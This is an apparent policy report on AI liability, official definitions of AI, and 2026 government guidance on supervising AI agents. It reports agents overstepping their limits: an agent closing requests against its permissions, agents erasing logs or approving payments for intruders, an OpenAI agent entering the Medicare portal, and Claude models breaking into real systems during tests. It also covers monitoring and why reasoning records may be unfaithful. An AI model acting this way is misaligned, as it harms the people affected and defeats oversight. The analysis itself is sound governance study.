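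If the maker sold the household robot in 2027 and it injured an infant in Lisbon, the family would not have to find out why. A court would presume that the robot was defective, because a cleaning robot that hurts a child in ordinary use has obviously malfunctioned. The maker could still escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time was insufficient to discover the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. The expert group had wanted to remove that defence for defects that arise after sale while the maker still controls the product's updates.

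The directive protects only human beings, and mainly against death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It would not apply if an AI agent lost a family's savings or ruined a small firm's accounts. The victims would depend on contracts and national fault rules, which the AI Liability Directive was supposed to make easier to use.

### American laws against AI personhood

Several American state legislatures ruled out electronic persons, although no state had proposed anything like them. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah's adds plants, bodies of water and the weather. Legislators were at least as concerned with campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and animals as with robots. Lawmakers elsewhere have since introduced bills that deal only with AI. A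 2025 Ohio bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or managing a company.

These statutes rule out holding the machine liable but don't determine who is. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closer to answering that question. It bars people and companies sued over an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The European Parliament had drafted nearly the same rule in 2020.

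The rule is weaker in California because it stands alone. The Parliament had combined it with strict liability or a presumption of fault, whereas a Californian who sues for negligence must still prove negligence. AB 316 also leaves other defences intact, including evidence about causation and about what the defendant could have foreseen. A robot maker cannot defend itself by saying that the robot acted on its own, but it can still argue that after two years of testing nobody could have expected what the robot did. That is the situation that worried the Parliament in 2017, and the statute does not resolve it.

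### Answered or dropped?

Officials treated the sound and unsound halves of Parliament's 2017 argument differently. They answered the claim that a robot might itself have to pay. The expert group showed that an electronic person would need someone else's money to do so, and nobody in the EU's institutions has replied. For contracts, older rules had already solved the problem by attributing a program's agreements to its user.

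Officials have only partly addressed the argument that some victims would find nobody liable. Members of the Parliament gave up electronic persons because they thought strict liability for operators would work better, but the Commission never proposed strict liability. The new Product Liability Directive covers most physical injuries. For financial losses, and for harm by a system that is not defective, officials dropped the argument without refuting it. The only proposal that dealt with these cases failed, so the gap in liability is about as wide as it was in 2017.

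Some writers still defend a limited legal personality. *Persona Ex Machina* (Mejia, 2025) repeats the Parliament's reasoning that the more independent machines become, the less their acts can be attributed to owners and users. But legislators can attribute those acts to whomever they like, as Australia did with its deeming rule. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, has published a better argument, based on an analogy with companies. The Institute argues that ordinary business liability discouraged people from building large enterprises until corporate personhood solved the problem, and that product liability might discourage useful AI in the same way.

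A defender in 2026 could build on this without claiming that machines have minds. Anyone who wanted to release an autonomous agent would have to register it, give it minimum capital and insure it. A victim would sue the agent at its registered address, without having to work out whether the model's developer, the firm that adapted it or the user was to blame. Those who financed the agent would share its profits and lose their stake if it caused harm, and its earnings would add to the money available for claims. Legislators could keep makers liable for defects as well, which would reduce the moral hazard that the EESC feared. Registration would also replace the question of which machines are autonomous, which has no workable answer. People now use such agents every day, though the signatories of 2018 could still call them science fiction. In 2025 the Law Commission mentioned legal personality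 as a radical option that might one day be worth considering, but did not recommend it.

Most of these benefits do not require legal personality. The 2017 resolution listed compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register as separate options, and any of them would work for an agent that remained somebody's property. An investor who wants to limit her losses can already set up an ordinary company to run the agent, including in Idaho.

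Legal personality would be most useful where no owner is left to sue. Suppose a student in Tallinn sets up an agent that sells translations, pays for two years of computing in advance and then disappears. The agent keeps taking orders, and a clinic loses money because of a badly translated leaflet. The student is liable, but nobody can find him. If the agent were a legal person with €10,000 in the bank, the clinic could sue it. But the student would have had to register the agent and deposit the money before he disappeared, and a careless owner would do that only if payment companies refused to serve unregistered agents. A rule that made them refuse could also require insurance, and the clinic could then claim from the insurer.

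## Official definitions of AI and guidance on AI agents, 2019 to 2026

Few governments ever considered making machines persons, but any rule about artificial intelligence has to specify which machines it covers. Between 2019 and 2024, officials settled on a common definition and dropped the requirement that a human define the machine's objectives. In 2026, several governments published guidance on AI agents, which they describe as programs that make decisions and take actions. They hold a person or an organisation accountable for all of those decisions and actions.

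### "Human-defined" objectives

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI on 22 May 2019. The standard defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for "human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Officials thus accepted from the start that a machine could make decisions, and their definition mentioned humans only as the source of its goals.

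On 8 November 2023, according to *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD adopted a new version of its definition of AI that no longer mentions humans. A system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs now include content, so the definition covers text and image generators. It also notes that systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment.

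The OECD gave two examples of implicit objectives. By obeying the traffic rules it is programmed to follow, a self-driving car serves the objective of protecting lives, which nobody programmed into it. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human-written text and partly from human feedback on its answers, rather than through explicit programming.

Neither machine chose a goal for itself. People wrote the traffic rules and the text, and gave the feedback. A lawyer could therefore have defended the old wording by reading "human-defined" loosely, but then the phrase would exclude nothing, because human choices lie somewhere behind every machine's goals. The new definition covers systems whose objectives nobody stated, which fairly describes language models as developers train them.

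This revised the official description of the machine after nearly four and a half years. It did not assign responsibility to anyone, and the OECD's standard is a non-binding recommendation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already left out "human-defined" when it adapted the 2019 definition for its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Congress had copied the OECD's original wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the phrase was still in the 2024 edition of the United States Code.

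The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, also referred to human-defined objectives. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition partly to align it with rules then under discussion in the European Union and Japan. Article 3 of the Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, repeats the new OECD text almost word for word. One slight difference is that a system "may" show adaptiveness under the Act, so a system that never changes after release is still covered.

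The EU AI Act's preamble describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. It excludes from the definition of AI any system that automatically carries out rules written only by people, so Australia's Robodebt system would probably not have counted. The definition determines which companies and public bodies have duties under the Act, and it can leave out machines that take decisions.

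### What officials mean by an agent

The AI Act does not define an AI agent. Inria (2026), the French national research institute for digital science, wrote in July that agentic AI still had no broadly accepted definition, including in law. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also acknowledged this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and listed common features instead. According to the framework, agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user.

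OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compares existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI and maps them onto the 2023 definition of an AI system. According to the summary in OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools when needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that split up a task and work on it over a long period with minimal human supervision. The landscape paper does not recommend what agents should be allowed to do or assign responsibility for them.

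The Government of Canada used nearly the same pair of definitions in its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which lists the OECD's paper among its references. In the body of the guide, agentic AI can consist of a single agent, but in the glossary it requires more than one.

Cybersecurity agencies focused on what can go wrong. On 1 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). *Careful adoption* defines agentic systems as relying on an AI model to interpret the world, "make decisions and take actions", and singles out their ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives". It gives minimising a server's downtime as an example of a goal, and warns elsewhere that an agent told to maximise uptime might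 switch off security updates because they require a restart. That goal is human-defined, but nobody chose the method, a problem that the wording the OECD argued over in 2019 and 2023 does not address.

*AI Insights: Integrated Agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology updated on 13 March, defines AI agents as programs that perform tasks autonomously with the help of a language model. Most of the advice, however, concerns "agent interfaces", which let staff who cannot program automate a process by describing it in plain language. The department repeatedly calls these products tools.

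Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) moved furthest from the word "tool". When it announced its own guidance on 4 June, the DTA (2026) described agentic systems as "a shift from traditional AI tools" that analyse data or generate content to systems that plan, reason and act with minimal human involvement.

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation invited comments on how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative to develop voluntary standards for them. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are binding. They cover services that generate text, pictures, sound or video for the public, and make the provider responsible as the producer of that content. This establishes who is responsible for a false statement, but is less helpful for deciding who is responsible when an agent deletes a file.

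*Mind the Gap* (2026), a legal study of eleven official frameworks, criticises their drafters for misunderstanding how agents work and lists anthropomorphism among four recurring failures. That criticism would also apply to the Singaporean framework, which calls the language model an agent's "brain". The anthropomorphism matters less for liability than it might, because none of these texts gives agents rights or duties on that basis.

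### Four ways to schedule a meeting

The Canadian guide explains autonomy with a meeting. Suppose a public servant needs to see Marc, Lisa and Darren next week. She could use any of four kinds of system:

1. **Assistive.** Calendar software suggests free times. She picks one and sends the invitations.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The system proposes a time and drafts the invitation, and she approves it.
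3. **High autonomy.** She types one sentence asking for the meeting. The system books it with permissions she has given it, logs what it did, and notifies her.
4. **Adaptive autonomy.** The system also watches everyone's calendars, proposes or makes changes within set limits, and refers exceptions to her.

If the meeting ends up on Tuesday at ten, she chose that time at the assistive level, and the system chose it at the high level. At the semi-autonomous level, who chose depends on whether she looked before clicking. Marc gets the same invitation each time and cannot tell who chose the time. With adaptive autonomy, the system may move the meeting after she has stopped thinking about it, without any recent request from her.

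This scale measures how much a system decides but not what it can affect. IMDA defines the two separately. An agent's "action-space" is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, and its autonomy is how much it can decide about how to reach a goal. An adaptive system that can only edit calendar entries is much safer than a semi-autonomous one that drafts bank transfers for a tired manager to approve. Canadian officials write that risk generally rises with autonomy, which is true of systems with the same powers. They address a system's powers separately, under a principle they call bounded autonomy.

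### What an agent may do alone

The six cybersecurity agencies give the strictest guidance. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. In the same introduction, they note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Some of their readers are therefore already going beyond this advice, and most of the document is about limiting the damage agents could cause.

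They want a human to approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They say designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. This matters because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge how serious it is.

The British department rules out "critical decisions" by these systems without "human expert insight", but does not explain which decisions are critical. It also advises staff to start with simple, predictable tasks, get a manager's written approval before switching an agent on, and record the agent in an inventory. It suggests that it may be reasonable to forbid agents to send reports to a group email address, because the person who set up the agent cannot know who is in the group.

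Under the Canadian guide, employees should by default let an agent read and draft but not send or change anything. If the agent needs to act, a person must confirm each action that alters a system, unless the likely effect is small and easy to undo. An agent could therefore book a meeting without confirmation, but not approve a grant. The guide also refers employees to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has its own requirements for decisions about people.

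The DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* allows two kinds of supervision. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person at set points, while one with a human on the loop runs by itself as a person watches and can step in. The DTA wants people to be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. It requires agencies to confirm that their data are fit for an agent's level of autonomy before taking the agent beyond early design or experiments.

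Singapore gives the most discretion to companies that use agents. Its scale runs from an agent that proposes while a human operates to one that operates while a human observes, and a company may choose any point on it according to the risk. IMDA's example is Dayos, a software firm that replaced its internal help desk with an agent. Before the launch, Dayos scored each kind of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes. The case shows that a company can apply the framework, but IMDA gives no error rates to show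 how well the division works.

### Who answers for it

| Text | Who answers for what the agent does | Whom the text binds |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework, Singapore | The organisation that deploys it and the people who oversee it | Nobody |
| *AI Insights*, Britain | The staff who build it, after a manager's approval | Nobody outside government; teams' own policies vary |
| Guidance of the six agencies | Whoever the organisation names in its policies | Nobody |
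| Canada's guide | A designated human owner | Nobody outside government; federal employees should follow it |
| The DTA's addendum, Australia | A human being whom the agency must name | Nobody outside government; agencies "are expected to apply" it |
| OECD's 2026 paper | Does not address this | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | The companies and public bodies that supply or use the system | Everyone within its scope |

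Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations in Singapore remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow the voluntary framework.

The Australian addendum most clearly shows the common pattern of describing agents as making decisions while holding people accountable for them. The DTA says that agents carry out responsibilities, but that a human is accountable "for the decisions made by these agents", even those they make autonomously over many steps. Canadian officials write that accountability "always ultimately rests with the designated human owner".

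People can be held responsible for decisions they did not make. Employers answer for their staff's decisions, and the American contract rules of 1999 bind people to agreements made by their electronic agents, even if nobody has reviewed them. But those are rules of law, and a government handbook cannot do everything that a law can. If an Australian agency lets an agent refuse a licence, the addendum can make an official accountable for the refusal. It cannot make the refusal count as that official's decision, as the deeming rule does for social security, so the refusal might be invalid even though an official is accountable for it.

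"Accountable" also means less here than "liable". Claimants will usually sue the department, while the named owner has to explain what happened, put it right, and perhaps face discipline. The six agencies ask organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies, but an internal policy does not bind an injured outsider or a judge. On the last page, the agencies disclaim responsibility for any loss from relying on the guidance.

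The Canadian text adds that the owner answers "even when the agent acts autonomously within approved permissions". Officials do not say who answers when an agent exceeds its permissions, which is the case most likely to cause a dispute. The sensible reading is that the owner still does, since she was supposed to make sure the limits worked.

Canada has gone further than the others in dealing with agents whose owners leave their jobs. The owner's department must pause the agents, switch them off or assign them to someone else. The department must also be able to stop any agent whose ownership is unclear. These rules would have covered the student who disappears and leaves an agent selling translations, if he had been a civil servant. They work because an employer controls the computers and knows who has left, but nobody has that knowledge about the general public.

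### Nine seconds a ticket

One of the Canadian case studies is about an agent that sorts requests from the public and drafts replies. During a busy period, it starts closing requests that nobody has dealt with, because some ways of replying in that software automatically mark a request as resolved.

Suppose Claire is the agent's designated owner and it handles 3,000 requests a day. If she spent a full seven-and-a-half-hour day reviewing them, she would have nine seconds for each. The six agencies accept that agents "can outpace human monitoring capability", and IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale. Claire would therefore be accountable for thousands of replies she had never seen.

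Whether that is reasonable depends on what she has to answer for. She can defend the decision to let this agent do this work with these powers, but she cannot honestly defend each reply, because she did not judge them individually. The officials' advice amounts to moving her effort from checking each action to restricting actions beforehand and reversing them afterwards, which relies on limited permissions, logs and reversible actions.

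In the good-practice version of the case study, the agent is meant only to draft and has no permission to change a request's status. If it tries to, it pauses and alerts the team. Staff also have a stop button and a way to reopen requests that they tested in advance. The limit on the agent's permissions fails and it triggers closures anyway, but staff notice at once and reopen the requests. The case study is fictional, but it is a fair argument for not depending on a single safeguard.

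An agent can produce far more log records than anyone will read, and the six agencies describe them as often repetitive and loosely structured. Claire could read a random sample of 100 of the day's 3,000 replies. If 30 of the 3,000 are wrong, she has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. If three are wrong, her chance is about 10 per cent. Sampling therefore reveals common errors more reliably than rare ones, which may be the worst.

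Someone may also tamper with the evidence. The six agencies imagine an agent that installs security updates and can write to every file on a company's computers. A dishonest employee asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The remedy is to keep logs where the agent cannot change them, which Canadian officials also require. In another of the agencies' examples, an intruder takes over a purchasing agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because they record a trusted agent doing what it was allowed to do.

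Officials disagree about recording an agent's reasons. The DTA suggests prompting a model to "think step-by-step" and keeping the output as a record of its reasoning. IMDA warns that such text may not faithfully explain what the agent did, citing research by the AI company Anthropic. IMDA's warning should carry more weight, because if Claire has to explain a wrong reply to a client, a record of what the agent read and sent is evidence, while the agent's own account of its reasons may be convincing but wrong.

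A closed request can be reopened, but a payment, a permanent deletion, a signed contract or an email that a client has already read and relied on can't be undone. For these actions the officials fall back on human approval. This brings back the problem of speed, because an agent that needs approval for every payment is only as fast as the person approving, and people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them.

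IMDA advises companies to track how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. But a low rejection rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is careless. The Canadian guide offers a better method, which is to have human experts occasionally do the agent's task themselves so that the department can compare the results. This measures the agent's accuracy directly and keeps the experts in practice.

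Officials also suggest using automated monitors, including other agents, to watch an agent. Monitors can keep up with the agent, but Claire is then responsible for two systems that she cannot fully check. If both use the same model, they may also miss the same things.

One person can reasonably answer for a fast agent if its mistakes are small and reversible. If they are large and permanent, she is responsible in name only unless she slows the agent down. The six agencies accept the loss of speed and advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. A company that bought an agent to save staff time has a reason not to follow that advice.

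### The Medicare portal

All this guidance is for organisations that choose to use agents. In June 2026, the month the DTA announced its addendum, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that no Australian agency had asked it to visit. The Prime Minister's office named the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal as one of the affected sites. According to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*, the agent accessed public and non-public files.

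OpenAI told the government about the Medicare breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). He considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that officials in Canberra were slow too.

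*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four similar incidents at a company other than OpenAI, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that some of their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

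The remedies in the 2026 guidance would have done little for Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. It had no agent to restrict, and OpenAI controlled the permissions, logs and off switch. A named owner inside OpenAI could have answered to OpenAI's managers without Services Australia knowing anything. An outsider in this position needs the company to tell it what happened and needs some legal claim against the company, but none of the agent guidance provides either.

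Australia's response addressed those two gaps. The government ordered a rapid review in September, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which had led the work on the May guidance, took part. On 10 November Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld its findings. The most important recommendation, quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that agents cause. Accepting it commits ministers only to considering mandatory reporting. But the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) had already reported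 in September that laws starting in 2027 might make companies disclose breaches.

The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Under Australian criminal law, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional, and prosecutors would struggle to find any employee who meant the agent to enter the portal. The Law Commission of England and Wales illustrated the same difficulty with an AI system that sends investors false statements no employee has seen. A failure-to-prevent offence avoids this difficulty because liability depends on what the company did to stop the conduct. Australia has used this form since 2024 for bribery of foreign officials. A company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent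 that. If ministers copy the model for AI, a developer would defend itself in court with its permissions, logs and testing, and the practices that the 2026 guidance merely recommends would gain some legal force.

White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in early October to members of an Australian parliamentary committee on AI and described new internal measures against rogue agents.

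In the EU the question is whether existing law covers such incidents. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

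Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the AI Act because it exempts research, testing and development before a company releases a model. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside a real company's network is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as gathering data about how a system performs its intended purpose, and a test that was meant to stay in a simulation does not fit that definition well. The Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and Australia is considering a similar requirement. If the lawyers are right, a company would have to report a break-in by a model it sells, but not the same break-in by a stronger model it was still testing.

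## What drove the revisions and how long they took

The time officials took to revise their positions varied widely across the nine cases. The American Patent Office replaced its guidance on AI and inventorship after 21 months, while 53 years passed between the treaty that required every moving vehicle to have a driver and the amendment that let an automated system satisfy the requirement. Most cases include several revisions, so the table gives the interval for the most important one in each, in completed years or months. Two rows start from CONTU's report of 31 July 1978, a date given in a footnote in *The Accommodation of Intellectual Property Law to Technological Change*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1986 study.

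| Case | First position | Later position | Trigger | Kind of revision | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American inquiries into computer authorship | CONTU, 1978: the computer is an inert instrument | Office of Technology Assessment, 1986: it may be a co-creator | New technical ability | Description | 7 years 9 months |
| British computer-generated works | Whitford committee, 1977: a mere tool | Act of 1988: some works have no human author | Industry lobbying | Description and attribution rule | 11 years |
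| US Copyright Office and generative AI | CONTU, 1978: the computer contributes no authorship | *Zarya* decision, 2023: software produced the pictures | Test case | Description, followed by a duty to disclose | 44 years |
| American patents | Guidance of 2024: AI may do what would make a person an inventor | USPTO, 2025: AI is like laboratory equipment | Change of government | Description, and the test for people who work alone | 21 months |
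| Contracts made by programs | UNCITRAL, 1996: a message belongs to the party that had the system programmed | UNCITRAL, 2024: an action belongs to the party that uses the system | New technical ability | Attribution rule | 28 years |
| Automated decisions in the EU | Directive of 1995: limits on decisions based solely on automated processing | *OQ* judgment, 2023: a credit score can be such a decision | Test case | Description, and who must comply | 28 years |
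| Driverless cars | Vienna Convention, 1968: every moving vehicle has a driver | Article 34 bis, 2022: an automated system can satisfy that rule | New technical ability | Deeming rule | 53 years |
| Electronic persons | European Parliament, 2017: consider legal personality for robots | European Parliament, 2020: unnecessary | None of the five | Proposed attribution rule | 3 years 8 months |
| Definition of AI | OECD, 2019: "human-defined" objectives | OECD, 2023: "explicit or implicit" objectives | New technical ability | Description | 4 years 5 months |

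### What the intervals measure

The median of the nine intervals is 11 years, but it depends on where the British case starts. Ministers repeated the Whitford committee's view in their white paper of April 1986, so the British interval could fairly start then. That would shorten it to about two and a half years and reduce the median to 7 years 9 months.

Officials also seem to have sped up, since the three intervals that began after 2015 are all shorter than five years. This is at least partly an effect of the calendar. A position from 2017 cannot have lasted 28 years by 2026, so a recent position gets into the table only if someone changed it quickly. The table also omits old positions that nobody has changed. The American uniform act on electronic contracts, for example, has kept its 1999 rules for 27 years. The UK Government proposed removing section 9(3) in March 2026, more than 37 years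 after Parliament passed it, but the section is still in force.

The legal force of the documents explains more of the difference. The four shortest intervals were all between texts that bind no court: two advisory reports, two parliamentary resolutions, two versions of an OECD recommendation and two sets of patent guidance. An agency can withdraw guidance by publishing a notice, whereas changing the Vienna Convention took an international amendment. UNCITRAL is the exception, since it took 28 years even though its model laws bind nobody until a legislature enacts them.

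A long interval between revisions is not necessarily a delay, since a position may last because it still works. CONTU's rule on authorship gave acceptable answers for most of its 44 years, when few people had a program that could draw a picture from a sentence. To measure delay, one has to start from when officials faced the problem. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns robots that run on general-purpose AI models, proposes "institutional response time" as one of several indicators. It acknowledges that there is little direct evidence yet about the use of such robots.

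Response time also depends on what officials have to change. NHTSA took twelve weeks to issue its letter to Google, which only interpreted existing rules, but more than ten years to propose the brake amendment, which would replace the wording of a binding rule.

### Which trigger fits which case

New technical abilities best explain four cases. The Office of Technology Assessment had seen programs that learned from their users, UNCITRAL had seen companies relying on systems that others designed and trained, and the OECD had to cover models whose objectives nobody had written down. Article 34 bis would have had no purpose before cars could drive themselves. But a new ability does not determine when officials respond to it. Learning programs existed in 1986, but UNCITRAL did not state that its rules covered unpredictable systems until 2024. Other pressures usually determined the timing. The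 OECD, for example, also wanted to match rules under discussion in the EU and Japan. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a forum post, says nobody has established what caused the recent surge in AI rules, and guesses that it came from striking breakthroughs combined with public attention.

Test cases best explain the *Zarya* decision and the *OQ* judgment. In both, a particular registration or complaint forced officials to decide what a machine had done. Most test cases, however, did not change the official position. Stephen Thaler's applications led to rulings in half a dozen countries, and nearly all the rulings reaffirmed that only a human can be an author or inventor.

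The British Act of 1988 included a special rule for machine-made works because companies lobbied for protection. Ministers had seen no need for such a rule until then. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment had predicted that copyright in these works would take on a new role, protecting a return on capital instead of encouraging authors, since a program is "indifferent to legal incentives". Parliament enacted something close to that two years later. By the 2020s most of the lobbying came from writers and artists who wanted the rule removed.

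The 2025 patent guidance is the only revision explained by a change of government. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) describes it as carrying out President Trump's order and signalling a "pro-patent, pro-AI landscape". The case law had not changed, so politics best explains the timing. *A Race for the Regs* similarly reports that between 1997 and 2014 American agencies finished regulations faster when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, and faster still when a statute set a deadline. Agencies can usually issue guidance without public comment, so they don't need to race to finish it.

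Accidents and scandals appear often in the cases but explain none of the nine revisions. They led to inquiries, new duties and restrictions. The SAFARI affair led France to limit automated profiling, and the Medicare breach led Australian ministers to consider compulsory incident reports. After Waymo's taxis drove through construction zones, California banned them from its freeways. None of these responses required anyone to settle whether the machine was a tool. Robodebt is the clearest example, because the scandal concerned ordinary arithmetic and Australian law had already accepted that a program could make the decision.

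No trigger on the list fits the European Parliament's change of mind about electronic persons. The expert group's objection about where a robot's money would come from probably persuaded the members. A new Parliament had taken office in 2019, but the vote of 626 to 25 seems too lopsided to be explained by a new majority.

### Theories of law and technology

The best-known theory in this field is a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, officials can still intervene but do not know what its effects will be. Once they know, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive (*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026). *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) finds three assumptions behind this, about timing, knowledge, and who has the power to act. It adds that Collingridge criticized the dilemma and proposed ways of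 keeping a technology controllable. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they examine the rest of his work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* defends the underlying idea and argues that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than Collingridge's formulation of it.

The table supports the early half of the dilemma better than the late half. The European Parliament took up electronic persons in 2017 with little idea of how robots would be used, and dropped the idea easily because nobody had acted on it. But after image generators became popular in 2022, the Copyright Office could still refuse to register their pictures, because a refusal did not require anyone to stop making them. In several cases the law was harder to change than the machine, as with the American standard that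 required a foot pedal, or section 9(3), which survives although the UK Government found "minimal evidence" that anyone actively uses it. The late half may fit AI agents better. By May 2026, when security agencies advised keeping them to low-risk tasks, organisations were already using them in critical infrastructure.

A simpler claim, known as the "pacing problem", is that legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technology. The American law professor Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. Technology Liberation Front (2018), an American policy blog, attributes the acceleration to inventions that build on one another, made possible by the steady improvement of computer chips. It cites the writer Larry Downes,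 who says that technology changes exponentially but legal systems change only incrementally.

The brake pedal is good evidence for this claim, but the long intervals in the other rows are less clear evidence. The credit score in *OQ* used a kind of statistics that European officials already had in mind in 1992, so it was not a technology they had failed to foresee. American patent officials returned to calling AI a tool while it was becoming more capable, and the European Parliament discussed legal personality for robots before any robot needed it. A pacing problem also implies that slow responses are harmful, but whether they are depends on the case. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the view that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking. CONTU's advice to leave the copyright statute alone is a fair example in the paper's favour, since Congress avoided writing rules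 in 1978 for machines that nobody could yet describe.

Researchers have tested one part of Marchant's account, that procedure has "ossified" American regulation, making it too slow to be useful. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, and their results largely contradicted this claim. Agencies issued many rules fairly quickly, and procedural requirements may have sped them up, although this effect weakened or reversed as a proposed rule grew older. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* responds to later work by the same researchers. It argues that people with detailed knowledge of particular agencies overwhelmingly regard slow rulemaking as a serious problem.

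Both sides can find support in NHTSA's work. The agency proposed its crash protection rule for automated vehicles in 2020 and finished it in 2022, which is quick, but it took more than ten years to propose the brake amendment. A study that measures only the time from proposal to final rule would miss that longer delay, which is the kind people usually mean when they complain about slow law.

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses rejects the picture of a race altogether. Her main article came out four years before Marchant's chapter, so it answers an older habit of speech, not him in particular. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that the metaphor treats law and technology as things whose progress one could measure. Most inventions cause no legal difficulty, and nobody needed a new statute for the electric can opener. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she points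 out that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Difficulty arises when a technology makes new conduct possible and the old rules fit it badly, which happens in four ways:

- **Need for special laws:** the new conduct may call for a rule, a ban or a subsidy of its own.
- **Uncertainty:** nobody can tell how an existing rule applies.
- **Wrong scope:** a rule covers conduct it should not, or misses conduct it should cover.
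- **Obsolescence:** the reason for a rule no longer holds.

This account fits the table best. Section 9(3) is a case of obsolescence, since it rests on the premise that computer-made works are costly to produce. The pedal requirement and the OECD's "human-defined" objectives had the wrong scope, because they excluded cars and models that their drafters did not want to exclude. Programs that trade with each other created uncertainty about contracts, and lobbyists in the 1980s complained of similar uncertainty in copyright. Misfit also explains why a rule can survive for decades and then fail within months, which a steady race would not predict. It does not explain the patent guidance of 2025, which no new conduct prompted, or how long officials will tolerate a misfit once they notice it.

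In *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, Kolacz and Quintavalla compared rules on money, windmills and data storage over several centuries. They concluded that regulators respond to the social effects of widespread use, and seldom to an invention alone. In 1444, for example, the water authority of Delfland, in the Netherlands, had drainage mills run whenever there was enough wind. The mills lifted so much water into the storage basins that the surrounding farms were in danger of flooding. In 1562, after long disputes between farmers on high and low ground, the authority set a fixed water level.

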